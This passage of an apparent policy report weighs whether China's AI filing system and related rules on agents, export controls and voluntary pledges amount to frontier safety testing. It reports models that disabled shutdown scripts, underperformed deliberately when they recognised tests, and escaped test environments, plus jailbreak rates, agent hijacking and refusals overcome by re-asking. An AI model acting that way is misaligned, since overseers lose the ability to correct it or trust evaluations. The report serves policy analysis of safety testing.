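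#### A highly capable model that stays inside the company

If a developer uses its strongest model only to write code and run experiments, the Chinese assessment does not apply, however capable the model is.

The coalition's own wording is also weak here, because a clause that requires a test "before release" would not cover this model either, whichever country it was in. The EU Code goes further with lighter tests during development, but its full assessment is due only when the model goes on the market. Members could hardly criticise China for an exemption that their own condition allowed. If they are worried about loss of control, they need to extend the condition to internal use in every country.

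#### A weak chatbot with a vast audience

A final hypothetical case is a simple chatbot, years behind the frontier, that 200 million people use every day. A frontier evaluator would soon lose interest in it because it could not help anyone build a weapon. The Chinese authorities would still put it through the full assessment because it could influence so many people.

The Chinese approach has some merit for a weak chatbot, which can still give bad medical advice, invade people's privacy or repeat a falsehood to millions. Averaging over many answers is a sensible way to measure such failures, and a coalition might wish to copy parts of the test. But the filing would not show whether the testing condition was met, because the chatbot is not a frontier model.

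### Content controls and wider safety work

Researchers disagree about whether China's long experience of controlling content helps it deal with more severe risks. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan predicted that Chinese rules would drive new research as companies tried to comply, and that the rules would spread abroad as the default settings of exported Chinese technology. If he is right about the research, companies that must control what their models say will learn how to find bad behaviour, correct it and test again, and they can put those skills to other uses.

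There is limited evidence so far that years of content control have given Chinese models strong general safeguards. If they had, the models should be difficult to jailbreak, but Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that they are easier to break than the leading American ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be making their models refuse too broadly because they risk punishment for letting something through and little for blocking too much. They could not rule out other explanations, including spillover from safety training aimed at similar kinds of harm. A developer with those incentives would have good reason to make its model refuse more, but less reason to test whether a patient attacker can get past the refusals.

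Colville goes further, arguing that people abroad have mistaken a shared vocabulary for shared priorities. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", and disputes similar conclusions by Sheehan and by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. His main evidence is the 2025 standard. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standard, so he thinks it is a fair guide to what they meant by "safety". In his account, the standard protects users to some extent but puts the regime's political security first. He adds that helping an authoritarian government to shape public opinion is on some lists of catastrophic AI risks.

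China Media Project's evidence that the standard is about content security is persuasive, and Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* treats it the same way. The evidence is less persuasive about the companies and officials involved, who could put political control first in one document and worry about biological weapons in another. As Colville reports it, Sheehan claimed only that official uses of "AI safety" had *started* to include international concerns, which a standard devoted to content does not refute.

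The most important objection for a coalition is that accepting a filing as frontier safety testing would credit a pass that depends partly on suppressing political speech. In *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026), the Human Rights Foundation warned in July 2026 that cooperation on AI guardrails must not mean ignoring censorship and repression. If members accepted such filings, other governments could introduce similar controls and claim the same credit without ever testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

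## China's other rules and standards on dangerous capabilities and loss of control

The filing requires no test for weapons development, cyberattack or loss of control. Chinese authorities discuss all three hazards in other documents, which a Chinese delegation would surely present to the coalition. Those documents would make up for the missing tests only if at least one of them required developers to test for these hazards before release.

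| Instrument | Issuer and date | Legal force | Main hazards | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | Weapons misuse, cyberattack, loss of control and many others | No |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | National legislature, in force January 2026 | Law | AI risk in general | No |
| Rules on human-like AI services | CAC and four other departments, April 2026 | Binding | Risks of services that imitate people | Security assessment, as for other public services |
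| Policy on AI agents | CAC, economic planner and MIIT, May 2026 | Policy guidance | Agents exceeding their authority, automated attacks, data leaks | Only in sensitive sectors, with details to follow |
| Standard on agent safety | CAC in charge, drafting approved July 2026 | Mandatory once issued | Leaks, excessive permissions, misuse of tools | Depends on the final text |
| Safety benchmark | MIIT research centre, July 2026 | None yet | Content, fairness, privacy, robustness | No |
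| Export control list | Commerce and science ministries, October 2026 | Draft, with registration already compulsory | Cyberattack, sandbox escape, self-copying | No test named; a ban or licence before export |
| Notice on devices with agents | MIIT, November 2026 | Binding on device makers | Permissions, data security, fraud | Yes |

### Guidance on weapons and loss of control

TC260, the committee that drafts the standards for the filing, published *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance, and has revised the framework every September since. Version 1.0 paired types of risk with technical and managerial measures. The risks included access to knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 1.0 also said that nobody could rule out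 a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, has more detail on both subjects. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a warning from it about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The drafters feared that terrorists could get such knowledge from models that search collections of documents for their answers. They proposed that developers keep sensitive material about these weapons out of training data.

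For open-weight models, leaving hazardous data out of training has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals does not recover knowledge the model never learned. The user could still give the model the missing documents. Filtering is a safeguard, but it does not replace an evaluation, because a developer can filter its data without testing what the finished model knows.

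Version 2.0 treats loss of control similarly. It recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers provide circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A company could install these controls without checking whether its model would try to bypass them. Version 2.0 comes closest to a testing requirement when it recommends "establishing an AI safety assessment system", which implies that the existing system is incomplete.

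Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the current version of TC260's framework on 14 September 2026. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists risks including models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the framework describes cases reported by the industry in which some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test. In other cases, models broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. This resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face.

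TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less dependable. A model that recognises an assessment could behave well throughout it and differently afterwards, which is a main reason why frontier testers do not rely on answers alone. The committee also wrote the standard under which assessors count acceptable answers, and it has not yet changed that standard to address this problem.

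The new version also covers AI agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. It warns that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open-weight models and that developers cannot fix every copy. It calls for research into principles that countries could agree on for catastrophic risks.

Some entries would be harder for a coalition to accept as safety concerns. For example, TC260 lists other countries' export controls, which can cut off chips and software, as a risk inherent in AI. A coalition that includes the United States probably would not recognise the whole document as equivalent to its own list of hazards, but it could recognise individual entries.

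The framework also offers a way to select models for harder tests. Version 2.0 introduced a scheme for grading risks, which regulators in each industry are meant to adapt. In version 3.0, the grade depends on how intelligent a system is and on where and how widely people use it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, says there are five grades. Whether a model requires a filing doesn't depend on its capability, so a grade that includes intelligence would be an improvement for a coalition concerned with frontier models. Officials could reserve dangerous-capability evaluations for the highest grade.

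None of this binds developers. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, gave version 3.0 somewhat more weight. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he said that it is not a mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A company might therefore be wise to follow the framework, but a coalition could not point to a rule that the company would break by releasing an untested model.

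### Statements by Chinese leaders

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Framework 3.0 contains almost the same phrase. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

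Wang Lihong, deputy director of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, made the most specific statement. According to Reuters' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, she said on 1 September that incidents in which models escaped their test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". Her agency administers the large-model filing, so officials close to the filing knew about the hazard and took it seriously.

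These statements make it less likely that Chinese regulators see loss of control as a purely foreign worry. They are weaker evidence about testing, because a government could try to keep AI under human control without testing it before release, for example by limiting what agents may do, requiring an off switch or investigating accidents.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into one of China's main internet statutes. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. The article does not require developers to test models for any particular hazard, nor does it make release depend on test results. Regulators could cite it as a legal basis if they later imposed such requirements.

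A general AI law would be a more obvious place for that duty. The State Council's 2026 work plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into a broader law. That research could take years, and a coalition could not assess a bill until it was published.

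In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued rules extending the existing system to AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. The rules require security assessments and algorithm filings, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. This supports the view that the filing system can cover new subjects. But the authorities chose these services by type, and a companion chatbot need not be especially capable.

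### Rules for AI agents

Regulators have focused mostly on AI agents in 2026. On 8 May the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planner) and the MIIT jointly issued a policy on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes it as part of the drive to spread AI through the economy. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a translation.

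The policy divides decisions into those only a user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Agents must not exceed their authorisation, and users keep the final say. Developers should build guardrails into agents and become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from misconduct. The risks it lists include data poisoning, system vulnerabilities, loss of operational control and the use of agents for automated attacks.

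The passages on testing are much more tentative. The three agencies propose to "study agent security testing technologies" and "explore the establishment of an agent security evaluation system". These are plans to explore testing, so a coalition could not treat them as a requirement to test. The policy is equally tentative about traceability, meaning a reliable record of what an agent did, and suggests exploring blockchain for this purpose in important applications. Commentators who wrote in October 2026 about CAC requirements on behaviour controls, traceability and safety testing were most likely referring to this policy, which covers all three. Reuters still cited it that month for its rules on abnormal behaviour and extra testing.

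In sensitive sectors and key industries, the policy calls for the CAC and each sector's regulator to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, it relies on self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms.

This division makes sense for many harms, since a faulty medical agent can injure a patient, whereas a faulty diary agent usually only wastes time. But it is a poor guide to frontier hazards. An office agent built on a very capable model could find software vulnerabilities just as well as one built for a power company, yet the policy would put the office agent in the lightly regulated group.

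Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, and can shut it down. This view helps to explain the approach, since it implies that regulators should check the limits. However, Framework 3.0 describes reported cases in which some models took permissions without authorisation or disabled their shutdown scripts, and these cases count against relying on limits alone. Testers would need to find out whether a particular agent stays within its limits when breaking them would help it finish a task.

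#### The mandatory standard

The national standard now being drafted could require such a test. In July 2026 the Standardization Administration approved work on *Basic Requirements for Agent Application Security*, according to Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). The CAC is in charge, and a standards institute, China Mobile and the national computer emergency response centre are leading the drafting. The standard will be mandatory, unlike the 2025 standard for generative AI.

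The standard's purpose is also promising, because the drafters intend to turn broad limits into technical requirements that assessors can test, and to provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical evaluation. The reference to market access suggests that an agent might have to meet the standard before public release. The same report lists leaks, permissions that get out of control, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention as the main concerns, and notes that the risk has spread from what AI systems output to what they do on their own.

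That shift would bring China's tests closer to frontier safety testing than the content review is. Checking whether an agent stays within its permissions is a way to examine conduct related to loss of control. It would reveal less about a chatbot's knowledge of pathogens, which does not depend on tools or permissions. The standard also covers only products and services for the public. A developer that used its strongest agent only internally would still be exempt, even though the May policy mentions safety throughout research and development.

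#### Identity codes and device tests

Other rules are further along. Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026) reported in June that a national standard on how agents connect would give agents a common identity management system. Identity codes help investigators establish which agent caused an incident, but they do not help anyone predict before release whether an agent will cause one.

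On 6 November the MIIT issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. Xinhua reported that it was meant to encourage new products while tightening management of them. The requirements, listed in IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), include tests of how the agent works with the device, which must be done before the manufacturer can get a network access licence. The manufacturer must also have the device's fraud risks and fraud protections assessed.

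The notice is stricter about updates than the published rules for the large-model filing. A manufacturer that upgrades an agent over the internet must submit a plan to the MIIT and then a report on the rollout. It can formally offer the upgraded agent only after the ministry has organised an expert review. If the large-model filing had a similar procedure, a coalition could be more confident that officials had examined the version in use.

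The tests concern permissions, communications, data security, users' rights and how the agent carries out tasks. They do not cover weapons or self-copying. The notice shows that a Chinese ministry can introduce pre-market testing of agents within six months of a general policy, but it did so through an existing licensing system for telecoms equipment. China has no comparable licence for training a frontier model or publishing its weights.

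### The MIIT benchmark

On 13 July 2026, the MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began recruiting companies and experts for a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

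Chen also reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The 2025 standard has the same number of risks and categories, so the benchmark probably follows the standard's list. If so, it would not add weapons or loss of control, and none of the six headings suggests that it would.

The centre's planned common platform could still improve on assessments in which companies write their own questions. It would include automated fuzzing, in which software bombards a model with unusual inputs, along with stress tests and human oversight. The centre also intends to address jailbreak attacks.

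The notice sought participants to help build the benchmark but did not make it a condition of release, so for now a Chinese company could launch a chatbot without using it. The centre wants the benchmark to support industry compliance, so the CAC might eventually use the results in the filing.

### Export controls tied to dangerous capabilities

A draft export rule comes closest of any Chinese text to regulating models by their dangerous capabilities. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 restrictions that would require a licence. The ministries allowed a month for comments, but exporters had to begin registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately.

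One of the proposed bans covers AI with strong cyber capabilities. Colville's summary of the criteria, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, includes high success rates at producing and running malicious code, evading cybersecurity defences, escaping sandboxes (isolated test environments) and self-replicating. Officials would struggle to apply these criteria without measuring what a model can do.

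The draft would also require a licence to export frontier models. A model would qualify if it met any one of three criteria:

- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train it, which is ten times the threshold in Anthropic's proposal to Congress;
- it ranks in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard, for example for intelligence or usage.

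Unlike the filing's trigger, these criteria would separate frontier models from ordinary ones. The leaderboard test is especially useful because it would adjust automatically as models improved.

The draft would be of limited value to a coalition because it would control the transfer of a model abroad, not its release in China. A model that met the criteria for the cyber ban could still become a public chatbot in China if it passed the content assessment. Members might be glad that China kept such a model from criminals in their countries, but the condition concerns whether China tests models for safety on its own territory. The ministries may also have wanted to protect an advantage as much as to prevent harm, since ChinaTalk describes the list as a tool that has given Beijing leverage over countries dependent on Chinese technology.

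It is also unclear what counts as exporting a model. The registration rules apply when a company sells or licenses a technology abroad or transfers control of it to a foreign owner, and the commerce ministry can add other cases. Publishing weights online might count as foreign licensing, since developers usually attach a licence to them. For Colville, the central question is whether the system will just add paperwork or become a new way to control open-weight models. He adds that the bans would not cover technology already in the public domain.

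The draft could make a verifiable condition harder to meet. A Chinese developer might need a licence to send a frontier model's weights to a foreign laboratory for testing, and sending the weights of a model with the most dangerous cyber capabilities might be illegal. The coalition and China could avoid the problem by letting foreign testers work inside China, or by writing an exception for safety testing into the final list.

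### Promises by companies and research institutes

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open, and support research on frontier safety. The promise to have testers attack models resembles part of the Seoul commitments. Because the Chinese commitments are voluntary, a regulator could not use them to stop a company from releasing a model.

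On 4 November 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the MIIT, launched a self-discipline pact on AI agents with 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that the members promised risk assessment, monitoring, behaviour controls and circuit breakers to prevent unauthorised actions, privacy leaks and loss of control. These promises largely repeat what the May policy asks for and show that large companies accept its direction, but the CAC would still need a binding rule to make a reluctant company comply.

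The most complete Chinese plan for frontier safety testing comes from outside the government's rule-making. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published a framework for managing frontier risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

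The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. A developer whose model stays below the yellow line can release it with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development or deployment. This is close to what the EU Code requires of its signatories. The framework also ties release decisions to capability tests, which neither the Governance Framework nor the agent policy does for frontier models.

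The framework is currently voluntary. If the CAC adopted its thresholds, China would have much of the substance of a frontier testing regime. The framework also shows that China has people who know how to write such a regime, so a coalition could reasonably treat a lack of expertise as a poor excuse for not having one.

The China AI Safety and Development Association has mainly represented China in discussions abroad, so it may be poorly suited to running the tests, even though Chinese research institutions launched it in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that a new international organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Framework 3.0 partly fits that prediction because its principle on international cooperation names the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a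 platform. Neither body is known to have the power to hold back a model in China.

### Two readings of the Chinese approach

On a hopeful reading, China is building frontier safety testing through standards, the same way it built content testing. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance such as the Governance Framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would.

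The rules on agents support this reading. The decision to draft a mandatory standard came less than three months after the May policy, and the MIIT had a test for devices by November. The authorities can also act before their rules are ready. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its regulation, according to The Standard. An official worried about a dangerous model could perhaps arrange a similar delay without a new law.

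The sceptical reading is that the documents on weapons and loss of control are only statements and place no conditions on a model's release. Weapons misuse has been in the Governance Framework since September 2024, but more than two years later no Chinese rule or standard requires developers to test for it. TC260 left weapons out of its 2025 standard for generative AI, even though its own framework already covered them.

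The comparison with content is also flawed, because the government required content assessments before standards explained how to carry them out, whereas guidance on weapons and loss of control came first and no law yet requires an assessment. Even if a new recommended standard set out excellent tests for biological risk, companies could skip them unless the CAC required those tests in the filing or a mandatory standard included them.

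The newest official text also focuses on content where it addresses risks from a model's output. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data and AI for comment. According to IT之家, they would require AI companies to take reasonable measures against generating prohibited content, violating people's rights or contradicting mainstream values. A company that took such measures might face less legal liability. The draft is mainly about data, so one wouldn't expect it to set out a full safety regime.

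China may have delayed because its models were less advanced than American ones, which gave it less reason to hurry. Reuters reported that CAC officials told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested in September that Chinese developers might have to make further advances before they encountered incidents like those in the United States. But if the officials' estimate was right, Chinese models could reach, by about January 2027, the level of the American agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

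The evidence supports different readings for different hazards. China seems to be using standards to build a testing regime for agents that exceed their authority. It has drafted capability criteria for cyberattack, but only to control exports. On biological and chemical weapons, it has issued warnings and recommended filtering training data. A coalition that applied the substantive reading today would have to conclude that none of these instruments provides the test missing from the filing.

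### The text that would settle the question

The mandatory agent standard, which is not yet final, is the most important document to follow on loss of control. The case that China's assessments could satisfy coalition testing conditions would be much stronger if the standard required assessors to try to make an agent leave its sandbox, copy itself, disable its shutdown mechanism or exceed its permissions, and barred companies from offering an agent that failed. If the final version requires only permission lists, identity codes, activity logs and a documented off switch, the sceptical view would be closer to the truth, because a company could meet all of those requirements without learning how its agent behaves under adversarial testing.

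For weapons, the decisive text would probably be an addition to the large-model filing, made through a CAC notice or a revised standard. New questions about pathogens in the existing banks would not be enough, because a model can pass by refusing them. The text would have to contain something like this:

> Before a model above the stated capability level becomes available to the public, the provider shall test whether it can give substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. The testers shall use a version without refusal training. The provider shall not release the model if the result exceeds the stated limit.

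No Chinese authority has published such a clause, which would name the hazard, require testers to measure ability and attach a consequence to the result. It would also have to define the capability level, and the ministries could borrow the criteria in their export draft. The phrase "available to the public" would have to include publishing the weights if the clause is to cover open-weight models. Covering a developer's internal use would require earlier testing, before the company gave the model access to its own systems.

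## What outside tests of Chinese models show and what outsiders can check

If Chinese models that passed the CAC's assessment also did well on frontier safety tests, the assessment might be worth more to a coalition than its question banks suggest. Since 2025, government laboratories and private groups have tested several leading Chinese models for cyber capability, answers on sensitive biology and resistance to misuse. The results are informative about the models, but much less so about the assessment.

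### Whether the tested models passed the Chinese assessment

To link a test result to the assessment, a researcher would need to know that the model had completed the large-model filing and that the testers used the version Chinese officials had seen. Public evidence does not establish either point. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal testing centre, published the most detailed of the evaluations, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which does not mention a filing.

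DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all offer chatbots to the Chinese public, so each presumably has at least one service filed with the CAC. But a filing covers a service, and the company can later switch that service to a newer model. The CAC records few changes to existing filings, so its public list is a poor guide to which version officials tested.

The testers also mostly did not examine the Chinese chatbot itself. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's API. It warned that tests through the API might give different results, especially on safeguards.

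The Chinese standard's 90% pass mark does not account for the chatbot's filters, which the downloaded weights also lack. Testing the weights is therefore a reasonable way to check what the assessment did for the model itself, though a poor way to check the whole filed service.

### How close the models are to the frontier

A coalition's condition would apply to these models only if they were capable enough. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The widest gaps were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was only a modest improvement.

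By April 2026 DeepSeek had a stronger model, V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) placed about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI based the estimate on a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method assigns each model *i* a capability level θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(δⱼ − θᵢ)). After rescaling, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. At those scores, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of correctly answering a question that V4 Pro would get right half the time.

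According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched US models that were only about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. Both facts make CAISI's longer estimate more credible and give a coalition reason not to rely on developers' own scores.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was closer to the frontier. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a US model from December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute focused on cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly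 seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

UK AISI added that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. So even government testers do not always try as hard as the EU Code would require.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

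| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody gave it access and told it to. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Both tests covered only cyberattacks, and the hosting arrangements limited how many tests the institutes could run.

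GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are close enough to the frontier to fall under a condition that covers models "at or near" it. Under the Seoul companies' narrower wording, a Chinese delegation could argue that neither model needed a test.

### How well the safeguards held

The worst result was for R1-0528, a DeepSeek model from 2025. CAISI found that it responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that testers planted to divert them from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

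GLM-5.2 refused much more often when the malicious purpose was plain. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a model to develop an attack step by step using tools, though each task could run to 300 turns.

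SaferAI, a non-profit group, had a similar experience with GLM-5.2, which refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test either. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but UK AISI overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

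GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models and fewer than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. The testers scored whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A high score would therefore show that the model rarely refuses or holds back detail, but not that it could help anyone make a pathogen.

These results are consistent with the Chinese refusal test, which requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions. GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests but helps with the same kind of work when a user presents it as a technical task. This does not prove that the assessment produced the behaviour, since any developer that trains refusals mainly on plainly worded bad requests could end up with the same weakness.

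Comparing Chinese models with one another is more informative, because their developers face the same assessment. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaking and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models. If all of those models came from companies with an accepted filing, acceptance is compatible with quite different levels of protection, and a coalition could not use it to predict how a particular model would behave under attack.

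#### A comparison that favours the US models

CAISI tested the safeguards of US models with their developers' external filters switched on, as the public would use them. It added no such filters to the Chinese models, because someone running the downloaded weights would not have any. This is the right comparison for a criminal choosing a model to run at home, but it is less fair as a comparison of chatbots, since Z.ai can add protections to its own service that the test left out.

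The comparison also understates how easily somebody could misuse the Chinese models, because the testers used only prompts to try to get past GLM-5.2's refusals and did not retrain the model to remove them. US safeguards are not uniformly good either. The Next Web reported that another non-profit, Far.ai, had found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on nearly any request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

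### Testing inside China

Besides Western governments, the safety group Concordia AI tests models. Its platform monitors frontier risks in models from 15 developers around the world, and its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. On one measure of safeguards, where higher is better, only 40% of the models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Only the Claude and GPT families, both American, stayed above 80 across all the tests.

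Concordia has no obvious reason to favor US companies, so its findings make it harder to dismiss CAISI's results as a product of national rivalry. But Concordia's findings do not show that Chinese models as a group were weaker, because the low scorers could include models from other countries.

Concordia AI also tested honesty, because a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. On the MASK benchmark, four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. In a later headline in its *AI Safety in China*, from May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In an August headline, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

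The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote the voluntary framework that sets yellow and red lines, also tests models for frontier risks, although the filing does not require it. The February update of its analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers five areas, including cyber offence and persuasion.

#### What developers have disclosed

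Z.ai changed its practice within two months. CAISI noted that the company reported no results on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, and it published no safety framework for the model. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

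GLM-5.3's developer published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and released the weights after vetted security partners had evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Of the tests that Chinese developers are known to have tied to a release, this comes closest to frontier safety testing because it measured a dangerous ability, involved outsiders and delayed the release.

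Z.ai also did this by choice and decided how long to wait. Two weeks is a short time to repair a model that nobody can recall after release. Another Chinese developer with an equally capable model could skip all of this and still complete its filing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, but neither did the US company xAI or France's Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

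The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), contains the best evidence from outside China that Chinese rules improve safety practice. Its reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires, and the institute pointed to China's binding duties to label AI-generated content and report incidents. Many countries lack these benefits, but neither duty involves testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

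### Political answers in Chinese and English

If the assessment shapes models at all, its effect should be clearest on political subjects, which make up much of its question banks. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on questions where the Chinese Communist Party has a known position, and counted how many of the party's talking points the answers agreed with. The model's Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of them, roughly the same share as those of DeepSeek's R1-0528. Its English answers agreed with 7%, and its Spanish and Arabic answers with very few.

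The difference between languages is consistent with a company preparing its model mainly for a Chinese-language assessment, which TC260's standard allows because it sets no minimum number of questions for each language. It is also plausible that the model learned the party's positions from its training data, without anybody preparing it for a test, because Chinese-language text repeats those positions far more often than English text does.

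The score measures agreement, not refusal, so a model that declined to discuss a subject might get a low score. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the study of political requests described earlier, found frequent refusals. Together, the two studies suggest that political controls affect both what the models say and what they refuse to say, which fits the assessment's priorities. Graham Webster of Stanford likewise observed in The Next Web's report that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in cyber or biology.

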